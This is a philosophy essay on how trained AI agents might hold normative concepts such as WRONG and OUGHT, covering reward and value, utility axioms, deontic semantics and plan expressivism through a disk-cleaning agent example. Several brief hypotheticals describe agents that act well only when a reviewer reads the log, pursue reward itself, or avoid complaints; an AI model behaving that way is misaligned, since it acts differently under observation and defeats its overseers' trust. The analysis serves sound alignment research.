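# The content and structure of normative concepts in trained AI agents

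## What it is for a trained agent to have a normative concept

A normative concept is a concept that someone uses to settle or assess what to do, think or feel. GOOD, WRONG, OUGHT and REASON are standard examples. Descriptive concepts such as LARGE and ENCRYPTED concern how things are, and a person can apply them without deciding anything. No agreed test separates the two kinds, though most people can tell them apart. Metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies moral thought and talk, has dealt almost entirely with human beings, but its questions now arise for artificial agents too. A neural network trained to carry out tasks may come to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and to act accordingly, although nobody wrote down the standard it applies. There are then open questions, even for the people who built the network, about what that standard concerns, what form it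 takes and how anyone could find out.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) to free space on a full disk. The user's own files take up much of the disk. The agent can leave them, delete them, or archive them, which means compressing them and moving them to slower storage from which the user can recover them. If the agent archives them, it may do so because it classes destroying someone's work as wrong, or because archiving came next in most of the examples it learned from. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but only the first explanation involves a normative concept.

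### Four families of normative concept

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, divide normative categories into four main families, including the deontic, the evaluative and fittingness. The deontic family contains right, wrong, required, permitted and forbidden, which apply to actions, as in "the agent must not delete the files". The evaluative family contains good, bad, better and worse, and allows comparisons, such as that archiving the files may be better than leaving the disk full. Fittingness categories (appropriate, warranted, justified) apply primarily to responses. Giving money to a medical charity because people are dying is a fitting response, but giving because most of the doctors have brown eyes is not. An agent that archives the files only because a supervisor will read the log may also be responding unfittingly.

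The last family concerns reasons, the considerations that count for or against an action. The user's request for space is a reason to delete the files, and the lack of another copy is a reason not to. Reasons are contributory, meaning that each counts toward the final assessment without settling it alone, and a reason that is outweighed still has some force. In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child acts rightly but still has something to apologise for. All four families also span several domains, including the moral, the legal and the prudential (the domain of self-interest), so the same deletion can be legally permitted but morally wrong.

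The contrast between "good" and "right" matters most for what follows, because a standard built from one has a different structure from a standard built from the other. Knoks and Slavkovik list five differences between the two, which they take from the philosopher Selim Berker, though their list conflicts with his on the last one.

| Feature | Good and bad | Right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | Come in degrees | Do not |
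| Middle ground | Something can be neutral | No neutral status |
| Opposition | Bad is the reverse of good, not its mere absence | Wrong is the mere absence of right |
| Duality | None | Present |
| Dependence on the alternatives | Yes for Knoks and Slavkovik, no for Berker | No for Knoks and Slavkovik, yes for Berker |

Berker's position in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting* (2022) is the stronger one in this disagreement. Whether an action is permitted depends on what else the agent could do. Deleting the files is plausibly forbidden while archiving is possible. If the archive is offline and the disk is about to fail with a hospital's records on it, deletion may be permitted, though it destroys exactly as much as before and the destruction is just as bad. Adding or removing an option may therefore require a change in how actions are sorted into permitted and forbidden, but it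 need not change how two options rank by goodness.

In Berker's account, required and permitted are duals, meaning that an action is required exactly when not doing it is not permitted. Knoks and Slavkovik's claim that right and wrong are duals therefore also needs correcting. No similar relation holds for goodness, since it can be good to do something and also good not to do it.

### Content, and the state that carries it

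Philosophers commonly divide a thought into an attitude and a content. *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* (Faraci and McPherson 2017) gives the example of a person who first wonders whether she should be vegetarian and then judges that she should. Her attitude changes from wondering to judging, but the content, that she should be vegetarian, stays the same. Content is what a state represents, and it is distinct from the physical state that carries it. That physical state is a pattern of neural activity in a brain, or a pattern of activations in an artificial network. Activations are the numbers passed between the network's layers, and an engineer can measure all of them without knowing what any of them represents.

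Metasemantics is the study of what gives a word or state its content. Rival theories explain content in terms of causes, role in reasoning, or history. Philosophers also dispute whether normative words describe anything at all. Cognitivists hold that "deleting the files is wrong" states a belief, which is true or false. Expressivists hold that the sentence gets its meaning from the practical state of mind it expresses, such as a preference against deletion or a plan not to delete. If expressivism is correct, someone looking for a normative concept inside a network should look for whatever functions as a preference or plan, rather than for a representation of a property called wrongness.

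### Reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy is the mapping from states to actions that the agent follows. Training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Since an action can pay off later, the learning method often estimates a value function, the total future reward to expect from a state under a given policy:

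V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the expected (average) amount, r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas illustrates the difference between reward and value with coffee. Grinding the beans isn't rewarding, but it has value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is rewarding.

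Suppose a designer gives the disk-cleaning agent 10 points when space comes free and sets γ at 0.9. Deleting the files frees the space at once and has a value of 10. Archiving takes two steps. Compressing the files earns nothing, and then moving them off the disk earns the 10 points, so archiving has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the outset. Leaving the files has a value of 0, so the best policy is to delete them. If the designer also subtracts 4 points for destroying a file the user wanted, the value of deleting drops to 6 and the best policy is to archive.

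Knoks and Slavkovik use these components to give the normative families a meaning in reinforcement learning. An action in a state is good if its reward is positive, and right if it belongs to the best policy. In the second version of the example, deletion counts as good (it still earns 6) but not right, while compressing the files counts as neutral and right. They also note that a single number does not distinguish between different kinds of reasons. A penalty of 4 for deletion could reflect either the loss of a year's work or the breach of the user's trust. Knoks and Slavkovik first apply the mapping to self-interest, treating the reward as the agent's own interest for illustration. For morality, they introduce a separate reward function and apply the same categories to it. Neither step shows that a trained agent values what its reward measures.

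Modern language models go through at least two kinds of training. Pretraining adjusts the network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. In later training on human feedback, people rate or compare the network's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and this process adjusts the first network to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The network may learn much that bears on normative concepts before it receives any reward, because the pretraining text is full of people praising, forbidding, excusing and complaining.

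An agent may not value what the reward measured because in machine learning, as Haas puts it, the reward is the researcher's means of communicating what the agent should achieve, and communication can fail. For example, three agents might come out of training on disk-cleaning tasks. The first avoids destroying files that the user may want, the second avoids destroying anything in a folder named "Documents", and the third avoids whatever a reviewer of the log would mark down. If in every training task the wanted files were in that folder and a reviewer read the log, all three agents behaved alike and earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour any of them over the others. They would behave differently if a user kept her thesis in the downloads folder, or if nobody read the log.

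Training could also produce an agent that represents the reward itself and pursues it. As with any other possible result of training, we would need evidence that this had happened. The argument shows only that reward and learned values can differ, and we would need experiments to find out how often they do.

### Written values and learned values

This uncertainty does not arise in the same form for an agent with specified values, meaning values that somebody wrote into it as an explicit objective. The standard form of such an objective is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, so an engineer can read the numbers to see how the agent ranks deletion against archiving. The numbers can still be mislabeled, because calling a utility function ethical does not make it ethical. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem by Abel and colleagues, who call their table of numbers an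 ethical utility function. In the problem, an agent does not know whether the ethical thing is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, and it may act at once or first ask a companion. Baking earns 1 point in the state where baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 in the other state. If the two states are equally likely and asking carries no penalty, the expected score is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once, and 2 for asking first. The best policy is therefore to ask, and an agent that follows it kills the people half the time.

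Learned values are the evaluative dispositions that training leaves in an agent. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) places most popular methods at one end or the other of a scale that runs from hard-coded rules to learning without any direct statement of a moral principle, and it puts training on human feedback at the learning end. Board games offer a clearer comparison, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu 2026) uses for a related purpose. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions with an evaluation function that people had designed. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, learned from human games and from games against itself. But AlphaGo still combined the two kinds, because its designers fixed the aim of winning and left the evaluation of positions to training. Designers fix less of a language-model agent's aim. A prompt may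 tell the agent to respect the user's property, but its training determines how it interprets that instruction.

Lu draws a stricter line, between ethics that designers impose on a system and an AI's "own ethics". To have its own ethics, an AI would have to derive moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflict. Lu thinks current language models fail the first condition. These conditions may be sensible for owning a morality, but they are too demanding for having a normative concept. A child can be guided by the thought that hitting is wrong long before she derives any principle, even though her parents imposed that thought on her.

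### Detecting, speaking and acting

A network can be related to wrongness in at least three ways, and finding one does not establish the others. It may detect what people call wrong, in the sense that some internal state differs between acts that people condemn and acts that they accept. It may use the word "wrong" correctly. The concept may also guide it, so that classing an act as wrong affects whether the agent does it.

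There is good evidence of detection. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, gave 14 openly available models 227 pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. They traced which attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, moved the model's verdict. The heads that moved moral verdicts carried about the same share of the effect for verdicts about prudence, manners, taste and evidence (the ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not). On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a standard set of moral test cases, removing these heads reduced the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

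So the models have internal components that distinguish better conduct from worse, but these components are not specifically moral and may not be specific to conduct either. When the prompt omitted the word "morally", the same heads contributed as much for phrases in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, which suggests a concept broader than WRONG. All of this evidence concerns how a model completes a sentence, since the models had no opportunity to take actions such as deleting files.

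Competence with the word is easier to test and easier to overrate. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) recounts work from 2022 in which Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. Those models are long out of date, but the result shows how a high score on moral questions can depend on phrasing. Most later tests still ask for verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that all but one did. Two let the model act in a changing situation, and by their assessment only one made it pick out the morally relevant facts from raw information. The disk-space task requires this too, because the user mentions storage but not ethics, and the agent has to notice that some of the files are somebody's work.

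On guidance, Snoswell and colleagues say that current models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, which is a judgement about the literature rather than a measurement. *Artificial Persons* (2026) gives a more favourable assessment. It describes normative competence as the capacity to grasp, apply and act from norms across a wide range of circumstances, and finds a considerable amount of it in the most advanced language models. Acting from norms is the demanding part, because an agent can act in line with a norm by accident.

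One test, proposed in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023), measures how consistently an agent acts the same way as doing so becomes more burdensome. If the coding agent keeps archiving when archiving takes ten times as many steps, convenience does not explain its choice. But a permission setting that blocks the delete command would also pass this test, and it involves no concept.

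### Whether a normative judgement must motivate

Metaethicists have long debated a human version of the gap between detecting and acting. Internalists hold that judging that one ought to do something is necessarily connected to being motivated to do it, while externalists hold that the connection is contingent, however common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), many philosophers think motivating force is what marks a judgement as normative. For example, the belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection motivates only people who want a cure, whereas someone who concludes that she ought to take it normally feels some motivation to do so.

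Faraci and McPherson explain how the simplest form of internalism leads towards expressivism. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective follows a shopper who has a grocery list and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but the shopper uses his to decide what to buy, while the detective uses his to record what was bought. Beliefs work like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's. If only desire-like states can motivate, and an ought-judgement always motivates, then a desire-like state is present whenever there is an ought-judgement. The simplest explanation is that the judgement is such a state.

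Philosophers have offered counterexamples to the premise that ought-judgements always motivate. A severely depressed person may sincerely judge that she ought to get up, yet feel no motivation to do so. Some internalists reply that a faint motivation remains. Others restrict the premise to people whose attitudes cohere, or to people in a normal condition. Another counterexample is the amoralist, who calls things wrong and does not care. R. M. Hare suggested that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Externalists accept these cases as real counterexamples. They hold that ought-judgements usually motivate because most people happen to have motives such as kindness, prudence and the wish to be able to justify themselves.

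In one of Faraci and McPherson's cases, someone grows up without ethical concepts and then joins a society that has them. He learns how its members use "ought" and can follow any conversation, but he never feels the least inclination to do what he says he ought to do. He may seem to have only the inverted-commas concept. Pretraining puts a network in a similar position, since it learns how normative words are used from other people's sentences. An internalist would say that such a network acquires WRONG only if something also connects the word to what the network does. An externalist would say that it may already have the concept, and that the connection to action is a separate fact about it, which training may create and later training may remove. On both views, knowing that the coding agent can recognise a wrongful deletion is not enough to know whether it will delete the files.

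Even if an agent's recognition of what people call wrong causes its choice, it may do so by serving some other aim. An agent that wants to avoid complaints, for example, could use this recognition to predict them, and it would then archive the files for as long as it expected somebody to complain. Altering the internal state that does the recognising would change this agent's choice, just as it would in an agent that treats wrongness as settling the matter. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to hold the recognition fixed and remove the prospect of complaint.

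## Normative concepts as rankings of outcomes

An expressivist would look for two kinds of state inside a network, preferences and plans, and preferences are the simpler kind. On the view that normative concepts are preferences, an agent that judges archiving the user's files to be better than deleting them just prefers archiving them, and its values as a whole amount to a ranking of the outcomes it could bring about. A cognitivist can accept a similar picture, in which the ranking comes from the agent's beliefs about how good each outcome is. Economists and designers of artificial agents already describe agents by their preferences, so the view can draw on well-developed mathematics. Much of the dispute about the view concerns what that mathematics requires of an agent.

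### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent ranks archiving above leaving the files, and leaving them above deleting them. Its archiving tool sometimes fails and destroys the files. Whether the agent should use the tool depends on how much better archiving is than leaving the files, compared with how much worse deleting them is. The ranking does not contain that information. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to obtain it from preferences between gambles.

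*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in a form suited to artificial agents. Let A, B and C be gambles, meaning probability distributions over outcomes (a guaranteed outcome is a gamble that gives that outcome probability 1). A ≿ B means the agent prefers A to B or is indifferent between them, and A ~ B means it is indifferent. The gamble pA + (1 − p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

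- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Completeness requires the agent to compare any two outcomes, though it may be indifferent between them. Independence requires an agent that prefers archiving a file to leaving it in place to keep that preference when both options carry the same fixed chance that the disk fails first. Continuity requires that, for any outcome ranked between two others, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as attractive as the middle one.

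The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, gives a function that represents the same preferences.

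Because the scale is arbitrary, we can set archiving at 1 and deleting at 0. We then offer the agent a choice between leaving the files for certain and a gamble between archiving and deleting, and vary the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at a 70% chance of archiving and a 30% chance of deleting, then

u(leaving) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Leaving the files alone has a utility of 0.7. If the unreliable tool works 80% of the time and otherwise deletes the files, using it has a utility of 0.8, so the agent should use it. If it works only 60% of the time, using it has a utility of 0.6, so the agent should leave the files alone. The agent would make the same choices if we had set archiving at 50 and deleting at 10, which would put leaving the files alone at 38.

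This result shows only that a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. It does not show that the agent stores the number 0.7 or calculates an average, or that leaving the files is 70% as good as archiving them in any further sense. An agent that works by habit could have the same utility function as one that does the arithmetic, if they had the same preferences.

### From a ranking to "ought"

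A ranking suits "better" more obviously than it suits "ought", which does not come in degrees. Linguists have nevertheless explained the meaning of "ought" in terms of rankings, in work that stems largely from Angelika Kratzer. In *A Linguistic Turn in the Philosophy of Normativity?*, Broome describes the resulting account as established enough to count as the standard one in linguistics. He adds that philosophers of normativity care less about the quirks of the English word than about the underlying metaphysics.

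*Deontic Modals* (Carr 2016) explains why the account needs a ranking. In the simplest logic of obligation, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal possible world (a complete way things could have been), and permissible if it is true in at least one. This logic makes it false that you should rescue an abandoned dog instead of buying a designer puppy, because nobody abandons dogs in a morally ideal world, so there are none to rescue.

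Kratzer's solution uses two ingredients. One is the set of circumstances that the speakers take as given, such as the existence of abandoned dogs. The other is a set of norms, which ranks worlds as follows:

w is at least as ideal as w′ if and only if w satisfies every norm in the set that w′ satisfies.

You ought to do something if you do it in all the highest-ranked worlds that fit the circumstances, and you may do it if you do it in some of them. For example, among worlds that contain abandoned dogs, those in which you rescue one rank highest, so if there are abandoned dogs, you ought to rescue one.

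In the disk-space example, suppose the norms are that the user keeps her files and that she gets her space. Archiving the files satisfies both norms, leaving them in place satisfies only the first, and deleting them satisfies only the second. Archiving ranks highest, so the agent ought to archive. If the archive goes offline, the ranking of the three outcomes does not change, but the best available worlds now include some in which the agent leaves the files in place and some in which it deletes them, so it may do either. The account thus reproduces Berker's contrast between the good and the right.

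Leaving and deleting are also incomparable in this ranking, because each satisfies a norm that the other does not. This violates completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so no utility function represents the ranking, and leaving has no score like the 0.7 it had before. A ranking that violates completeness can still be sufficient for the grammar of "ought".

Defining "ought" in terms of the best worlds is open to question. An agent that archives the files and also writes the user a careful index does better than one that only archives them, but few people would say that it ought to write the index. *Kratzer Semantics* argues for weakening the truth conditions of "ought" by replacing "best" with "good enough".

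A ranking of final outcomes is not enough to determine what an agent ought to do under uncertainty. In the Miners Puzzle, which Carr also discusses, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability, and you cannot find out which. A flood is coming. If you block one shaft, all the water goes into the other and drowns anyone there. If you block neither, the water spreads and one miner dies. Most people judge that you ought to block neither shaft, because that saves nine for certain, while blocking one saves ten or none, five on average. Yet the best outcome is that all ten survive, which can happen only if you block a shaft. To serve as a standard of conduct, the ranking has to extend to gambles, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern ranking does, and it needs the agent's probabilities.

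This helps with the choice but not with all the sentences that people accept about the case. They also accept that if the miners are in shaft A, you ought to block shaft A. In Kratzer's account, an "if" clause narrows the circumstances without changing the ranking, so if blocking neither shaft ranks highest at the start, it still ranks highest once we suppose that the miners are in A. Some theorists reply that the context shifts between the two sentences. Others let the "if" clause change the ranking as well. The dispute continues. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) defends a contextualist theory in which "ought" depends on information and "q" does not always follow from "if p, then q" and "p".

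### Reading the ranking as a preference

Kratzer's account gives the conditions under which an ought-sentence is true, but an expressivist instead explains the sentence by the state of mind it expresses. In *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*, Silk (2015) proposes keeping the linguists' framework but reinterpreting its ranking as a preference, a view he calls ordering expressivism.

Treating normative concepts as rankings of outcomes is meant to solve a problem that negation raises for expressivism. Suppose that "the agent has to archive" expresses an attitude of requiring archiving. The natural view is then that "the agent doesn't have to archive" expresses an attitude of permitting the agent not to archive. Requiring the agent not to archive would be too strong, and merely failing to require archiving would be too weak, since someone who has never thought about the matter also fails to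 require it. But the expressivist must explain why it is inconsistent to require an action and permit the agent not to do it. She cannot appeal to the sentences' truth conditions, because on her view those come later in the explanation.

Silk defines both attitudes through weak preference, or liking one thing at least as much as another. A person requires the agent to archive if it archives in all of her most preferred alternatives, permits it to archive if it does so in some of them, and forbids it to archive if it does so in none. She therefore cannot both require archiving and permit its omission, because the agent would have to archive in all of her most preferred alternatives and fail to archive in some of them.

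The preferences also need to be conditional. A user may accept that either there is a backup or the agent has to archive, without accepting either half. Mark Schroeder objected that expressivists cannot explain this, because if a mind contains only factual beliefs and separate preferences, a person could accept the whole only by accepting one half. Silk answers that preferences can depend on the facts. The user may not know whether there is a backup, but prefer archiving if there is none and deletion if there is one. Formally, her state of mind is a set of pairs, each consisting of a way the world might be and the ranking that applies in that case.

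Silk builds on work by Jamie Dreier, who started from strict preference and counted a person as indifferent between two options if she ranked both above the same things and below the same things. Silk objects that somebody who prefers both vanilla and chocolate to being stabbed, and winning the lottery to both, might never have compared the two flavours. Dreier's definition could count her as indifferent when she is undecided. In a third state, a person has thought about two options and considers them incomparable, as a parent might if she could save only one of two children. Adding a free box of tissues to one option would not settle the choice for her, though it might if she were indifferent. An account of a trained agent's values would need the same distinctions, because an agent that has never compared two outcomes is not necessarily indifferent between them.

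Silk assumes for the sake of exposition that words such as "must" and "may" express preferences, but says that theorists who separate them sharply from words such as "good" may want to treat them as expressing a different attitude. He also leaves the coherence constraints on preferences to decision theory. Ordering expressivism's explanation of why normative judgements can contradict each other therefore depends on a separate explanation of why certain combinations of preferences are incoherent.

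A deeper worry is that "preference" is ambiguous. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three senses: a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for it, and a judgement in its favour, all things considered. If preferences are such judgements, the view is true but empty, because it explains normative judgements in terms of normative judgements. If they are dispositions to choose, the view is informative but probably false, because a depressed person can think it better to get up and still stay in bed. Silk avoids this problem by treating choices as evidence of preferences, not as what preferences consist in. A defender of the view therefore needs some inner state that usually produces choices but can fail to. A record of a network's choices would not by itself show that the network has such a state.

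### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is reinforcement learning's version of the claim that values form a ranking. It holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising expected total reward. To establish exactly when this is true, Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference relation between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions.

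The four axioms alone guarantee a reward of a kind. If u is the utility function, we can define the reward for a step t that follows a history h as the utility the step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

The trouble is that this reward depends on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require a complete memory. Designers normally want a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens to a preference between two histories, A and B, when the same step t is put in front of both. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

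u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. The earlier step may weaken the preference or erase it, but may not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and some discount of this kind represent them, so that u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The fifth axiom rules out some ordinary goals. Suppose a designer wants an agent to ask the user before it deletes anything, to delete the files if she agrees, and to leave them if she refuses. Deleting must then be better than leaving after a "yes" and worse after a "no". If each step records only what the agent sees and does at that moment, no Markov reward can express this goal, because the user's earlier answer reverses the preference. The designer can fix this by keeping the answer visible to the agent,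 so that deleting with permission and deleting without it become different steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about the wish to keep a promise, which a reward function cannot easily express unless each state includes the relevant history.

Limits on risk conflict with the independence axiom. Suppose the designer wants the agent to free as much space as possible while keeping the chance of destroying wanted files to at most 10%. A careful clean-up frees 40 gigabytes with no risk, and an aggressive one frees 100 gigabytes with a 20% risk. The careful clean-up is better because the aggressive one breaks the limit. Now suppose that, whichever option is chosen, there is a 50% chance that the agent does nothing. The careful option then frees 20 gigabytes on average, while the aggressive one frees 50 with a 10% risk. That risk is within the limit, so the preference reverses. Bowling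 and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate independence, and a variant of it to show that they can violate continuity.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that expressing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to satisfy all five axioms. Completeness excludes incomparable values, which some philosophers think happiness and justice are. Independence excludes risk-sensitive goals. (They call it "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name that often refers to a different condition, on how choices respond when the menu of options changes.) They recommend keeping reward as one way to express goals and being open to others.

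None of this shows what a trained agent values. The preferences in the theorem may belong to the designer, who can then use the theorem to check whether her goal can be stated as a reward. An agent trained on that reward may still learn to value something else. Learned values must have the form of a reward function only if they must satisfy the five axioms, and the proof gives no reason to think that they must. The hypothesis therefore doesn't show, as is sometimes claimed, that whatever an agent comes to value must have this form.

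### Values behind the preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the ranking view treats preferences as basic. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. "Preference" is a thin concept, which contains only the idea that one thing is better than another. Concepts such as honesty, health and beauty are thick, which means they combine description with evaluation. Someone who knows a person's preferences but not the values behind them is unlikely to predict how those preferences extend to new options.

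This objection applies to artificial agents too. Suppose two agents both rank archiving a user's files above leaving them in place, and leaving them in place above deleting them. One does so because it respects the user's control over her own work, and the other because it wants files to remain recoverable. If each could upload the files to a public website, the second agent may do it while the first refuses. Their ranking of the original three options does not reveal this difference.

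A complete ranking does distinguish the two agents, because it includes the public website along with every other possible outcome. But nobody could store such a ranking as a list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a list of comparisons between whole courses of events would take up enormous space and give little guidance in new situations. Something more compact has to generate the comparisons, and that is a better candidate for what the agent has learned.

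The generator could be a utility function that takes values such as helpfulness as inputs and gives each a weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this approach but think it falls short. It assumes that the agent can always trade one value off against another, but a person choosing between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom may find no answer. Helpfulness also cannot simply be observed, because applying the concept requires working out what somebody is trying to do and judging whether an action helped. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model human decisions in three stages. Separate procedures evaluate the options by each value, another combines the results where possible and leaves gaps elsewhere, and a final one chooses. They accept that a single scale is adequate in narrow settings such as grocery shopping or travel planning, where people readily make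 the trade-offs.

I give this objection more weight than their other main one, which is that expected utility theory offers no guidance about which preferences to have. An agent that ranks deletion first and archiving last can satisfy the four axioms as well as any other. This is decisive against anyone who hopes that coherence will make an agent decent, but it doesn't count against rankings as an account of normative concepts, because any such account has to cover agents with terrible values too.

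### Recasting a rule as a ranking

Rules seem to be the clearest example of a standard that is not a ranking. Suppose an agent follows the rule that it must never delete a user's files without permission. Two other agents are each about to delete a different user's files, and this agent can stop them only by deleting a third user's files without permission. If it ranked outcomes by how many users lose their work, it would delete the third user's files, but the rule forbids it from doing so.

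The standard reply in philosophy, called consequentialising, is to describe the outcomes in more detail until the ranking matches the rule. The description now includes who destroyed the files and whether that agent had permission, and the ranking puts any outcome in which this agent destroys files without permission at the bottom. An agent that picks the highest-ranked outcome will then obey the rule. Each agent needs its own ranking, since the other two must put their own unauthorised deletions at the bottom. With enough detail, the method covers almost any rule for choosing between outcomes that are certain. An exception is a rule that forbids every available option, because some option in a finite set always ranks at least as high as the rest.

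Reinforcement learning has a close counterpart. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for doing what a policy prescribes and −1 for doing anything else can make any deterministic, memoryless policy the goal. This reward adds nothing to the policy, and it erases the structure that separated the good from the right. On Knoks and Slavkovik's mapping, every right action is now equally good, every wrong action is equally bad, and no action is neutral.

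The main drawback of consequentialising is therefore that the ranking stops being informative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that a utility function can assign 1 to exactly the sequence of actions that somebody performed, and that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as maximising some utility function. If every pattern of behaviour fits a ranking, we learn nothing about a network by discovering that its behaviour fits one. The ranking also doesn't explain why deleting the files is forbidden, since deleting them ranks at the bottom because the rule forbids it.

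Fine descriptions of outcomes also weaken the axioms. If leaving the files when archiving was possible counts as a different outcome from leaving them when it was not, almost any apparent inconsistency disappears, and completeness requires the agent to compare outcomes that no single choice could offer it. An agent that refuses to run any risk of destroying the files, however small, violates continuity because it has no break-even point like the 70% in the earlier example. Counting "having run a risk" as part of the outcome could restore the axiom, but outcomes would then depend on the gambles that contain them, and the theorem needs outcomes that stay the same from one gamble to the next.

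A defender of rankings can avoid these problems by limiting in advance which differences between outcomes count. The view then makes falsifiable predictions. An agent for which leaving the files has a utility of 0.7 should use an archiving tool that works 80% of the time and refuse one that works 60% of the time, whatever the two tools are called. An agent that follows the rule against destroying files without permission would refuse both, and could do so by storing only the rule, without comparing the outcomes.

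## Normative concepts as plans

An agent that refuses to destroy a user's files, whatever the odds, seems to have settled what to do instead of ranking outcomes. Allan Gibbard built a theory of normative concepts on such states. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he proposed that to judge that an act is the thing to do is to plan to do it. If the disk-cleaning agent concludes that archiving is the thing to do, it has thereby decided to archive. Gibbard stipulates that the technical phrase "the thing to do" expresses decisions. His substantive claim is that ordinary words such as "ought" work the same way. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), he summarizes the theory by identifying normative beliefs with states of planning, or with restrictions on such states.

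People usually make decisions about their own future, but they make normative judgements about everybody. Gibbard therefore lets a person plan for the hypothetical case of being someone else. A user who says the agent ought to archive her files expresses a plan to archive them if in the agent's situation. Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, explains why that situation has to include the agent's identity. Suppose Jeremy thinks a thirsty man ought to drink, and Alice thinks he ought not to. If Jeremy were planning for Jeremy in the man's place, and Alice for Alice in the man's place, one person could consistently adopt both plans, so the two would not disagree. They disagree because both are planning for being that man, with his thirst, tastes and beliefs.

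The theory also covers judgements about what to believe. Gibbard's example is that we have good reason to believe in natural selection, but David Hume, who died in 1776, did not. Making this judgement means planning to believe in natural selection if one has our evidence, but not if one has Hume's.

### Pairs of worlds and hyperplans

Nobody has a plan for everything, but Gibbard models ordinary planning with an idealised plan that does cover everything, which he calls a hyperplan. A situation s consists of a possible world, an agent and a time at which that agent has a choice. If A(s) is the set of options open to the agent, a hyperplan h picks out some of them:

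h(s) ⊆ A(s), where h(s) is not empty.

The hyperplan permits the options in h(s) and rules out the others. It must permit at least one option and may permit several.

No actual thinker has settled every question of fact and every question of what to do, so Gibbard represents a state of mind by a set of pairs. Each pair combines a way the world might be with a hyperplan, which is a plan that covers every possible situation, and the set contains the pairs that the thinker has not ruled out. Learning a fact rules out the pairs whose worlds conflict with it, and deciding what to do rules out the pairs whose hyperplans conflict with the decision. The content of a sentence is the set of pairs at which it holds, and a thinker accepts the sentence when they have ruled out all other pairs.

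Suppose the agent can delete some files or leave them, and will see who owns them before it acts. In world w₁ the files are the user's, and in world w₂ they are the agent's own temporary files. Hyperplan h₁ permits an agent to delete only its own files, while h₂ permits it to delete either kind. Neither requires deletion. "I ought not to delete" holds at a pair of a world and a hyperplan if the hyperplan permits only leaving the files in that world. For the conditional, we can use the rule from elementary logic that "if p, then q" fails only where p holds and q does not.

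| Pair | Permitted | "The files are the user's" | "I ought not to delete" | "If the files are the user's, I ought not to delete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, h₁ | Leaving | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| w₁, h₂ | Leaving, deleting | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| w₂, h₁ | Leaving, deleting | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| w₂, h₂ | Leaving, deleting | Fails | Fails | Holds |

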